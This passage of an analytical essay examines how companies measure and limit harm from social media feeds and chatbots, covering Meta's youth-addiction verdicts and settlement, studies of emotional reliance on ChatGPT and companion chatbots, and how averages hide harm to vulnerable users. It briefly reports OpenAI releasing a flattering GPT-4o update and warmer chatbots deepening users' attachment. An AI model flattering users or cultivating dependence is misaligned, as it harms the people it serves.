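Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram employees didn't have goals to increase time spent, but Lanier presented documents that seemed to contradict this (Education Week, 2026). In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, Zuckerberg said time spent had been a major goal until sometime in 2017, and that the company had focused on other measures for most of the years since (Fortune, 2026). In Los Angeles he disputed Lanier's interpretation of the milestones. He described time spent as a way to track Instagram's performance against competitors, and said the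 focus was now on "utility and value".

Zuckerberg was in effect arguing that time spent had gone from a target to a monitored figure. That could be true of the milestones, depending on whether anyone would have had to explain the result or change the product if use had stayed at 40 minutes. It is harder to believe of the stretch goal, because Mosseri was trying to reach it.

Zuckerberg also defended the link between time and value. According to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, he started from the premise that people do more of whatever they find valuable. This is often true, but a company that measures time has to infer that more use means more value. That inference is much less reliable if self-control problems cause about a third of use, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated.

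### Where the cases stand

The Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. It also held Google, which owns YouTube, liable, and the verdict came to $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn it. Both companies appealed in July 2026, so the findings may be reversed.

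In another case, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta, and in August a court ordered the company to pay $567 million more into a fund to reduce harm to young people. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict. Also in August, a trial brought by four states began in Oakland, California. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, but it will pay at least $12 billion, and up to about $17 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later. Claims by individuals and school districts continue, and in late October Meta and Snap faced the second trial with individual plaintiffs (Reuters, *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social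 Media Addiction*, 2026).

The settlement mostly regulates use, with a two-hour daily limit for teenagers that only a parent can lift and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. It doesn't set a level of wellbeing that Meta has to reach, which is probably sensible given how little most surveys can detect. But Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If so, a limit on one company's apps could reduce use of those apps and do little for teenagers' sleep.

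### The case for each role

The best reason to make wellbeing a target is that teams work on what they have goals for. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, testified in Oakland that the company had sophisticated ways of finding fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected under-13s, according to PBS. Mosseri defended the company's record at the same trial. Targets can also work when they are narrow. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. "Worth your time" answers rose 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell 8–10%.

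But a broad target is easy to hit by accident. Suppose a wellbeing team tests 100 features that do nothing, with 6,400 answers per group, and launches those that show a significant improvement. Two or three will pass by chance, each with an apparent gain of about 0.04 SD. The team could add these up in good faith and report an improvement of about 0.1 SD, even though nobody is better off. It might also learn to raise the answers without improving anything else, which is the Goodhart effect again. A holdout would correct the false total but would not fix the Goodhart effect.

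A guardrail is less likely to be gamed than a target because nobody earns a bonus for raising it. A team can still get past one by asking for a generous margin of acceptable decline or by running a survey too small to detect harm. The more common problem is probably that people with authority make exceptions, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Those doubts would have been harder to set aside if they had been tied to a threshold agreed before the test.

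Monitoring takes little effort, and because nobody is trying to move the figure, it remains a fairly reliable check on the targets. Meta ran a continuing survey that asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and similar problems in the past seven days. But a finding has no effect until someone acts on it. In Instagram's test, hiding like counts slightly reduced reports of negative social comparison, but Instagram left the choice to users. According to an internal 2021 document disclosed in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of users chose to hide the counts, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Meta did not agree to hide them by default for teenagers until the 2026 settlement.

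Litigation also gives companies a reason not to monitor wellbeing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's internal research. If a company studies harm and does little about it, opponents can use the research as evidence, and a company can reduce that risk by not doing the research.

Outside measurement avoids this problem because a company can't cancel it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests outside surveys of regret to check whether platforms serve people's long-term preferences. Meta's settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to raw data, and for a research foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, though, so parents are unlikely to see them. The auditor can make Meta write a plan to correct a serious weakness,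 but its other recommendations aren't binding. Béjar wants obligations tied to results, with someone other than Meta measuring the level of harm.

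## Emotional reliance on chatbots and how it is measured

Holding a chatbot company to a limit on harm requires defining and measuring that harm. Developers and researchers have both tried to measure emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms one's relationships, responsibilities or ability to cope alone. The harm is much harder to measure than the dependence, because chat logs don't record whether someone has stopped seeing friends.

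### What counts as reliance

A nurse might talk to a chatbot for half an hour after night shifts, when nobody she knows is awake. She is seeking support and may also enjoy the conversations. If losing the chatbot would make her sad, she is attached to it, as people can be to a diary. None of this is emotional reliance by itself, but it becomes reliance if she stops answering her sister's messages because the chatbot is easier, or if she can't calm down without it.

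Addiction involves a loss of control, such as trying to stop and failing, or continuing despite serious harm. Someone could be addicted to a chatbot's adventure stories without wanting comfort from it. Another person could rely on a chatbot without losing control, for example by calmly deciding that it is better company than people and dropping their friends.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

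Estimates of emotional reliance on chatbots depend heavily on what counts as reliance. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that 28.9% had used a chatbot for emotional support. Their most common purpose was managing stress, and only 17.6% of them wanted company to relieve loneliness. The survey's figure for Britain was 59%, which is probably too high for the country as a whole. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used a similar question with a representative sample of 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had sought such support and 4% did so daily. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. Counting everyone who seeks support as reliant would give a rate around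 200 times as high.

### Three ways to look for it

A developer can use AI models called classifiers to answer questions about the conversations in its logs, such as whether a user expresses affection for the chatbot. Classifiers can cover millions of people, including those who would never fill in a survey, but they use only the conversation, which may not show whether a user who types "you're my best friend" also sees friends in person.

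Researchers can also survey users and match the answers to usage records. In a survey, they can ask about friends and family, which the records mostly leave out. But only some people answer, and a correlation between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which came first.

A randomized trial can show cause and effect only for things researchers can assign, such as chatting with a bot for five minutes a day. Researchers can't ask participants to neglect their friends, and trying to make participants dependent would be unethical.

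### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used all three methods in research they published in March 2025. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote one of the researchers describing the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

Phang and colleagues ran 25 classifiers on logs of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. Five classifiers checked for the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. When one of these detected its theme, more specific classifiers checked for things like pet names or requests for support. The team focused on ChatGPT's live voice feature because they expected it to encourage attachment more than text does.

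"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" examined about 6,000 heavy users, each of whom had been among the 1,000 most active users of the voice feature on at least one day. Even among them, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for signs of emotional engagement, often doing so in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, most people's rates stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. The logs can't show whether those increases were caused by ChatGPT or by something else in users' lives, such as a divorce.

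This method can make people who have long conversations look more attached than they are. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and a single flag is enough to mark the whole conversation. It will mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones, even if none of them contains anything emotional. For the main log analysis, the team avoided this problem by having the model judge each conversation as a whole, and they adjusted for length elsewhere.

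The survey received 4,076 responses in November 2024, from 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 randomly chosen users of the voice feature. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. A minority of each group considered it a friend.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,539 recruits, 981 of whom finished. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. One third used text, one third a neutral, professional voice, and one third a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Within each group, people either chose their own topics, got a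 daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), or got a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

The researchers scored loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence, and problematic use. Emotional dependence covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use covers excessive or compulsive use that does harm. Emotional reliance, as defined above, falls somewhere between emotional dependence and problematic use.

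By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every participant had a chatbot and the time of year could have produced both. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The researchers didn't measure it before that, so the trial would miss any dependence that developed in the first few days.

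The comparisons between conditions are better evidence, though the differences were small. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those who used either voice were less lonely and showed less dependence and problematic use than those who used text. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent.

Comparing people who spent the same amount of time partly undoes the random assignment. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen, while someone who talked for six minutes was about average. If keen users tend to become more dependent whatever the format, this comparison makes text look worse than it is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries summarize the result as voice mode making no difference, which seems safer than saying that voice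 protects people.

The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. This is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues assigned the format and topics, but participants chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, so the result isn't just that lonely people use chatbots more. But a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT for longer. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) says that the link with longer use isn't causal evidence. The same caution applies to the finding that people who saw the chatbot as a friend did worse.

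The trial provides some causal evidence that design affects how much people use a chatbot. The engaging voice raised daily use by about 40% over text, although listening to an answer takes longer than skimming one.

### How many people, and how many false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users show three kinds of warning signs. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's chief executive (cited in Raicu, *About chatbot psychosis*), and close to 1 billion by July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*).

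| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion, if the share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |

The three rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign. The last column gives only a rough sense of scale, because OpenAI has changed its models since 2025 and warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

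With conditions this rare, even a very accurate classifier makes a lot of mistakes. Suppose 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users:

- 1,500 are reliant, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 are not, and the classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

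About 2,350 users are flagged, and 1,350 of those flags (57%) are correct. If the specificity were 99%, there would be nearly 10,000 false flags, and only 12% of all flags would be correct. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Whether 57% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. Suggesting a break does little harm to someone who didn't need one, but contacting their relative would be much worse.

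The same errors distort the headline figures. In the example, the classifier flags 0.235% of users although only 0.15% are reliant. A company can correct for this if it knows how accurate its classifier is:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the published 0.15% were the uncorrected share of users flagged by such a classifier, the true share would be about 0.06%. OpenAI's post doesn't include error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far off its estimates are, or in which direction.

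OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies by about 80% in conversations showing signs of emotional reliance. That figure measures only the replies, so the number of reliant users may not have changed. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as undesirable is open to dispute.

### Giving people a chatbot

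Researchers have since run several trials that give people a chatbot, or a particular kind of conversation, and measure the effects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran two of them.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group. People followed advice on serious matters nearly as often as advice on trivial ones. Yet those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse afterwards than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the two groups were doing equally well.

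This trial measured influence more than reliance, since a person can follow one piece of advice and never use the chatbot again. The trial also had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether 20 minutes with a chatbot is better than nothing.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to studying reliance itself. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to create five versions that sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly, from cold and formal to warm and confiding. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal topics or about British politics.

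The researchers tested whether people would keep wanting the chatbot even as they liked it less, as happens in some addictions. On a 100-point scale, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who had the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. The effect was strongest for a moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the neutral setting to that level of warmth.

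Kirk and colleagues also tracked whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. For 23% of people, sadness rose while liking fell, meaning they had come to want the chatbot more but like it less. About a quarter would fall into this group even if the two trends were random and unrelated, so the comparison between versions, which were randomly assigned, is more informative. The warmer versions led about one more person in every 23 to fall into this group, or one in every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

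None of this affected wellbeing much. After four weeks, people with warmer and colder versions had the same emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD. Those who discussed emotional topics were 0.06 SD worse off than those who discussed politics, but no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once. This suggests that the emotional conversations probably weren't harmful in themselves and that the political ones may have done people some good, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the one-conversation and four-week studies.

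*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 SD or more, so this result does little to rule out the small effects that larger trials report. People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, for better or worse, but the trial did not randomize how humanlike it seemed to them, so that perception may not have caused the difference.

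Apps built for wellbeing have done better. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to get access to Flourish, an app with an AI coach, or join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD. Their loneliness had also fallen a little faster and their sense of belonging had grown. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. Two of the six researchers work for the company behind the app and a third holds shares in it. The students also knew whether they had the app, so some of the gain may come from expecting to feel better.

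In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup were still less distressed a month later than a control group. Their distress had fallen by 9.8 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 7.3 in the control group, so most of the improvement would have happened anyway. The control group's improvement is a good reason for caution about *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), which compares users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, with themselves four weeks earlier and reports better sleep and life satisfaction. People often look for help at a low point, and many would have recovered somewhat without it.

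### Taking it away, and watching for a year

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports an experiment in which researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. It ran between May and July 2026, and a browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

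These people rarely used ChatGPT for comfort. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. An assistant may make people a little lonelier without any emotional reliance, just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone. A classifier that detects signs of affection would miss this effect.

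The estimate is fairly uncertain. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. More people finished in the two-week group (86%) than in the one-day group (74%), and about a fifth of the two-week finishers used AI when they had agreed not to. However, the gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the ban ended, at 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered again.

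The best evidence here on people who chose a companion chatbot and kept using it comes from Zhang and colleagues' two surveys of Character.AI users, taken about a year apart. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 SD for each extra SD of intensity. People who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, by about 0.14 SD for each SD less time. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 SD of wellbeing lost through reduced contact for each extra SD of intensity, which is very little for an average user.

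The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because the researchers measured chatbot use, contact with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. A person who became depressed during the year might have seen fewer friends and turned to a chatbot as a result.

### Why the results seem to clash

| Study | Who, and for how long | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 British people, one conversation | Personal advice or hobbies | No difference in wellbeing after 2–3 weeks |
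| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British people, 4 weeks | Warmer or colder chatbot | More attachment, no difference in wellbeing |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people, 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant overall effect on social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, 6 weeks | Wellbeing app or waiting list | More positive feelings, slightly less loneliness |
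| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less loneliness without AI, same mood |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users, about a year | Heavier or lighter use, not assigned | Lower wellbeing with heavier use |

A chatbot app can reduce loneliness even if giving up chatbots reduces it too, because the products and the alternatives differ. Flourish prompts students to do things like compliment someone, and the students on the waiting list got no such prompts. ChatGPT answers the recipe question that someone would otherwise have phoned a relative to ask. Neither result is much evidence about a companion that somebody talks to instead of going out.

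The length of exposure probably matters as well. Five minutes a day for 28 days is 140 minutes in total. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening passes that on the third day, and the Character.AI users had about a year. If reliance works by slowly weakening friendships, a month of short sessions would end before the effect showed. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew while wellbeing did not change, which is consistent with this possibility but equally consistent with attachment that never does any harm.

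Most people in the trials also didn't choose what they were doing. Someone paid to discuss gratitude for five minutes isn't neglecting other people to do so, and may not want to confide in a machine. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people before and after a 28-day trial with assigned topics whether they would turn to an AI, a person or both about personal matters. As its title suggests, such support was better only for people who chose it. Being assigned a topic still shifted people's preferences about whom to turn to, so a trial may understate a chatbot's benefits while correctly detecting a change in habits. In studies of people who did choose, whatever led them to a companion chatbot may also explain their wellbeing.

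A more direct test would be to recruit people who already use a companion chatbot every day, pay a random half to stop for several months, and track how much both groups see other people. It would probably still miss the most reliant users, who may be the least likely to accept payment to stop. The abstention trial had the same limitation, since it included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

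## Averages, vulnerable groups and heavy users

Even a trial that recruited the most reliant users could miss harm to them, because researchers usually report an average. Suppose a new feed raises wellbeing by 0.10 SD for 90% of users and lowers it by 0.40 SD for the other 10%. The average effect is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.40 = +0.05 SD. The feed would pass a wellbeing guardrail, even though it lowers wellbeing for one user in ten by more than self-help therapy typically raises it. Harm to smaller groups is even harder to detect from an average. If an update to ChatGPT lowered wellbeing by 0.5 SD for the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the average would fall by less than 0.001 SD.

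An A/B test also can't identify the people a feature harmed, because each person gets only one version. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm to a person by comparison with how that person would have fared otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose 60% of users say they are doing well with the old feed and 65% with the new one. The new feed may have helped 5% of users and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40% and harmed 35%. The test results would be the same in both cases.

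A company can narrow this down by dividing users into groups before the test and comparing the versions within each group. People who work on feeds disagree about how much this would reveal. At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, people from several platforms said they often see large differences by country, age and frequency of use in how users respond to ranking changes. Others thought that most ranking changes have about the same percentage effect on every group, and that differences big enough to matter are relatively rare.

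If the second view is right, my invented feed, with its gains and losses, is unusual. But the same percentage increase can still affect people very unequally. A change that raises views of misinformation by 10% adds one post a month for someone who saw 10 a month and 50 for someone who saw 500. Platforms could also easily miss groups that differ in wellbeing but not in use.

### Whom a survey reaches

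The average also depends on who answers. Suppose an app has 900 light users, who watch 10 videos a day each, and 100 heavy users, who watch 300 each, and the new feed harms only the heavy users. They make up a tenth of the users but 77% of the views, so a survey that appears on a random sample of views, like Kuaishou's, would get most of its answers from them.

| How the company samples | Answers from heavy users | Average effect it finds |
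|---|---|---|
| Random views | 77% | −0.28 SD |
| Random accounts | 10% | +0.05 SD |
| Random accounts, after 30 heavy users have quit | 7% | +0.06 SD |

Sampling views can show whether a typical view is satisfying, but not how a typical user is doing. Sampling accounts gives too much weight to light users. Someone who opens the app twice a year counts as much as the two-hour viewer, though the app can hardly affect the light user's life. In the last row, the feed looks slightly better because some of the people it harmed have left. To avoid this, a company has to keep everyone who started the test in the results and try to reach those who quit.

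A company can correct a survey that samples views by giving heavy users' answers less weight, but this makes the result less precise. In the example, only about 231 of 1,000 answers come from light users, and those have to represent 90% of the people. The weighted average is only about as precise as one from 284 randomly chosen users.

### Do effects differ between people?

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Critics, including the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, replied that this figure combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link was stronger for girls who used social media heavily.

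A small average association between use and lower wellbeing is compatible with serious harm to a minority. If each extra SD of use lowered wellbeing by 0.40 SD for a tenth of adolescents and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be 0.04 SD, and use would explain only 0.16% of the variation in wellbeing. The same association could also come from a tiny effect on everybody, or from unhappy adolescents spending more time online.

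In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15, six times a day for a week, how happy they felt and what they had been doing on social media. On average, they felt no better or worse after passive use, meaning reading or watching without posting or messaging. But 46% tended to feel better after it, 44% felt about the same and 10% felt worse.

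That 10% is about six people. Each adolescent answered about 34 times on average, and a correlation from so few answers can easily be off by nearly 0.2. The cutoff for "worse" was −0.1, so some of the six may have been counted as worse by chance. But the statistical model fit the data significantly better when it allowed passive use to affect each adolescent differently, so the differences are probably not all due to chance.

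A larger study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), found much more harm in 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days. For about 60% of them, heavier use went with lower scores on at least two of three measures (wellbeing, self-esteem and closeness to friends) and higher scores on none. For another 13.6%, it went with higher scores on some measures and lower scores on others. Heavier use of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram generally went with lower scores, while heavier use of Snapchat and WhatsApp went with similar or higher scores. The earlier study didn't cover TikTok and asked only about happiness, which may explain part of the difference.

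Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that the diaries can't show cause and effect. An adolescent may watch hours of TikTok because the day went badly, or message friends on WhatsApp because they already feel close to them. Age, gender and how clear a sense of self the adolescents had didn't reliably predict who did worse, though the sample may have been too small to tell.

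The people who do worse also change over time. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, followed 297 adolescents for three weeks in late 2019 and again in June 2020. The link between an adolescent's social media use and happiness in the first period barely predicted the link in the second (a correlation of 0.11). About half moved between the groups who felt better, worse or no different, and only 3% felt worse both times. The pandemic lockdown between the two periods may have changed the link, and noise in each person's estimate would also weaken the correlation. Still, vulnerability may often be temporary, lasting a few months after a breakup, for example, rather than a lasting trait.

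### Instagram and body image

The best-known company research on a vulnerable group came from Instagram. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published findings from leaked internal slides. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. According to another, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

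Facebook (now Meta) replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues, and that most of those girls said Instagram made no difference or helped. It also said that body image was the only one of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, where more of the teenage girls affected said Instagram made things worse than said it made them better. It added that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers.

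The company was right that the one-third figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If half of teenage girls felt that way, the figure would be about one in six of all girls. But the experience of most girls, who were unaffected or better off, is a poor guide to that of the third who said they felt worse, and girls who already feel bad about their bodies are the ones a company would most want to protect. The girls were also judging Instagram's effect on themselves, and they could have overestimated or underestimated it.

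### Protecting the most exposed

A diet video may be fine for most viewers, but an endless stream of them could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that Singh and colleagues developed for this problem in 2021. The software calculates what share of each user's recommended items are "unhealthy", then averages that share over the few percent of users with the highest shares. According to *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021), the recommender's training reward is positive user feedback minus a health-risk penalty.

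Suppose diet videos make up 2% of what 950 users see and 40% of what the other 50 see, for an average share of 3.9%. One change halves the share for the 950 and lowers the average to 2.95%. Another cuts the share for the 50 from 40% to 25% and lowers the average to 3.15%. A team that tracks the average would choose the first change, and one that tracks the 5% of users with the highest share would choose the second.

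The method reduced unhealthy recommendations both on average and for the most exposed users. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a change to YouTube's recommender that targeted the top 5%, but the other accounts present it only as a research method, so it may never have run on the live service. One advantage is that it doesn't require diagnosing users. But the most exposed users aren't always the most vulnerable. They may include dietitians, while a few videos could upset someone recovering from anorexia.

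Conditional value at risk is the average outcome among the worst-affected share of people. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (Togashi, Oka and colleagues, 2023) uses it to improve recommendations for the users a system serves worst. The software repeatedly finds the threshold that separates these users from the rest, gives them more weight, and retrains. If nine users have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, ordinary training minimizes the average, 1.4, whereas this method can target the 5. Loss here measures how badly the system predicts what people choose, so the method helps people with unusual tastes, who aren't necessarily unhappy.

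### Alternatives to the average

The simplest alternative is to report results by usage band, such as the heaviest tenth of users. The moral reason is that a gain for light users does nothing to compensate heavy users for a loss. In the opening example, where the harmed tenth lose 0.40 SD, 100 answers per version from that tenth would be enough to detect the loss. Detecting a loss of 0.05 SD would take 6,400 answers per version from them, or 64,000 per version in total if the company surveys all users equally. The company also has to base the bands on use before the test. Otherwise, if the new feed turns unhappy people into heavy users, the company will be comparing different kinds of people.

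Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a harmless feature is tested on 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a significant effect. A threshold strict enough to bring this chance back to about 5% nearly doubles the number of answers needed from each group. A company can limit the problem by choosing a few groups in advance, but it may then leave out a group that the feature harms.

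A second alternative is to compare the average wellbeing score of the lowest tenth under each version, on the grounds that people who are doing worst have the strongest claim to help. If scores follow a bell curve, detecting a change in this average takes about 3.7 times as many answers as detecting an equal change in the overall average. The comparison can also miss harm. If the heavy users in the example started out happier than most, the lowest tenth would be mostly light users, and their scores would rise.

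A company could instead combine everyone's wellbeing with a formula, which economists call a social welfare function. The simplest one is a sum. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies a recommender that maximizes total user welfare when creators need a certain amount of engagement to survive. Such a recommender might show some viewers a slightly less suitable video to keep a small channel going for its fans. Maximizing the total can therefore help a minority, but the feed that harms a tenth of its users also raises the total.

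Parfit defended the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. If the harmed tenth are worse off than the others, and their losses count more than 2.25 times as much as the others' gains, the feed fails (the break-even point is 0.09 − 2.25 × 0.04 = 0). But the data don't determine the weight, and a high weight makes the result depend on a few people's noisy answers. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* also raises the objection that better engineering can often help badly served users without making the feed worse for anyone else.

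To help vulnerable people directly, a company has to identify them, which intrudes on their privacy. Time spent on the product is little help. *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that depressed adolescents posted as often and scrolled for as long as their peers, but reported feeling twice as insecure. The company would need more intimate data, and would have to keep collecting it if vulnerability changes within months. A system that can detect that someone is developing an eating disorder could also be used to sell them diet products.

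Fixed limits avoid much of this. They are morally justified because some harms are too serious to trade against small benefits. If gains and losses are simply added up, a gain of 0.001 SD for each of 100 million people outweighs a loss of 2 SD for each of 10,000. But severe harm is rare, so it is hard to test whether a feature has breached a limit on it. To detect a doubling of a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a company needs reliable records for about 235,000 people per version.

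Limiting what people see is easier. According to giga.law's *YouTube Limits Recommendations to Teenagers for Sensitive Topics* (2023), YouTube limits repeated recommendations to teenagers on topics such as body image. It chose the topics with a committee of independent experts on child development and media. YouTube only needs to know a viewer's age to apply the limit. But the limit also applies to teenagers who would not have been harmed, and it does not cover a vulnerable 25-year-old.

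## Paternalism and the user's right to choose

YouTube could extend its limits on body-image videos to the vulnerable 25-year-old, but it would then be restricting what adults can watch for their own good, which is paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only in the belief that it will make them better off. The last condition excludes a lot of what companies do. If YouTube limited the videos only because it feared a lawsuit, adults would lose just as much choice, but the limit wouldn't be paternalistic.

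### Overriding, steering and withholding

A company can override a user's choice, steer it, or withhold what the user asks for, and OpenAI has done all three with ChatGPT.

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some messages to a more cautious model, whichever model the user had picked. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* gives acute distress as an example of a trigger. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch applied when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). According to The Decoder, users can learn of a switch only by asking. Someone who picked a warm model to talk about a divorce could therefore get a different one without knowing it. This overrides the user's choice and comes close to meeting all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

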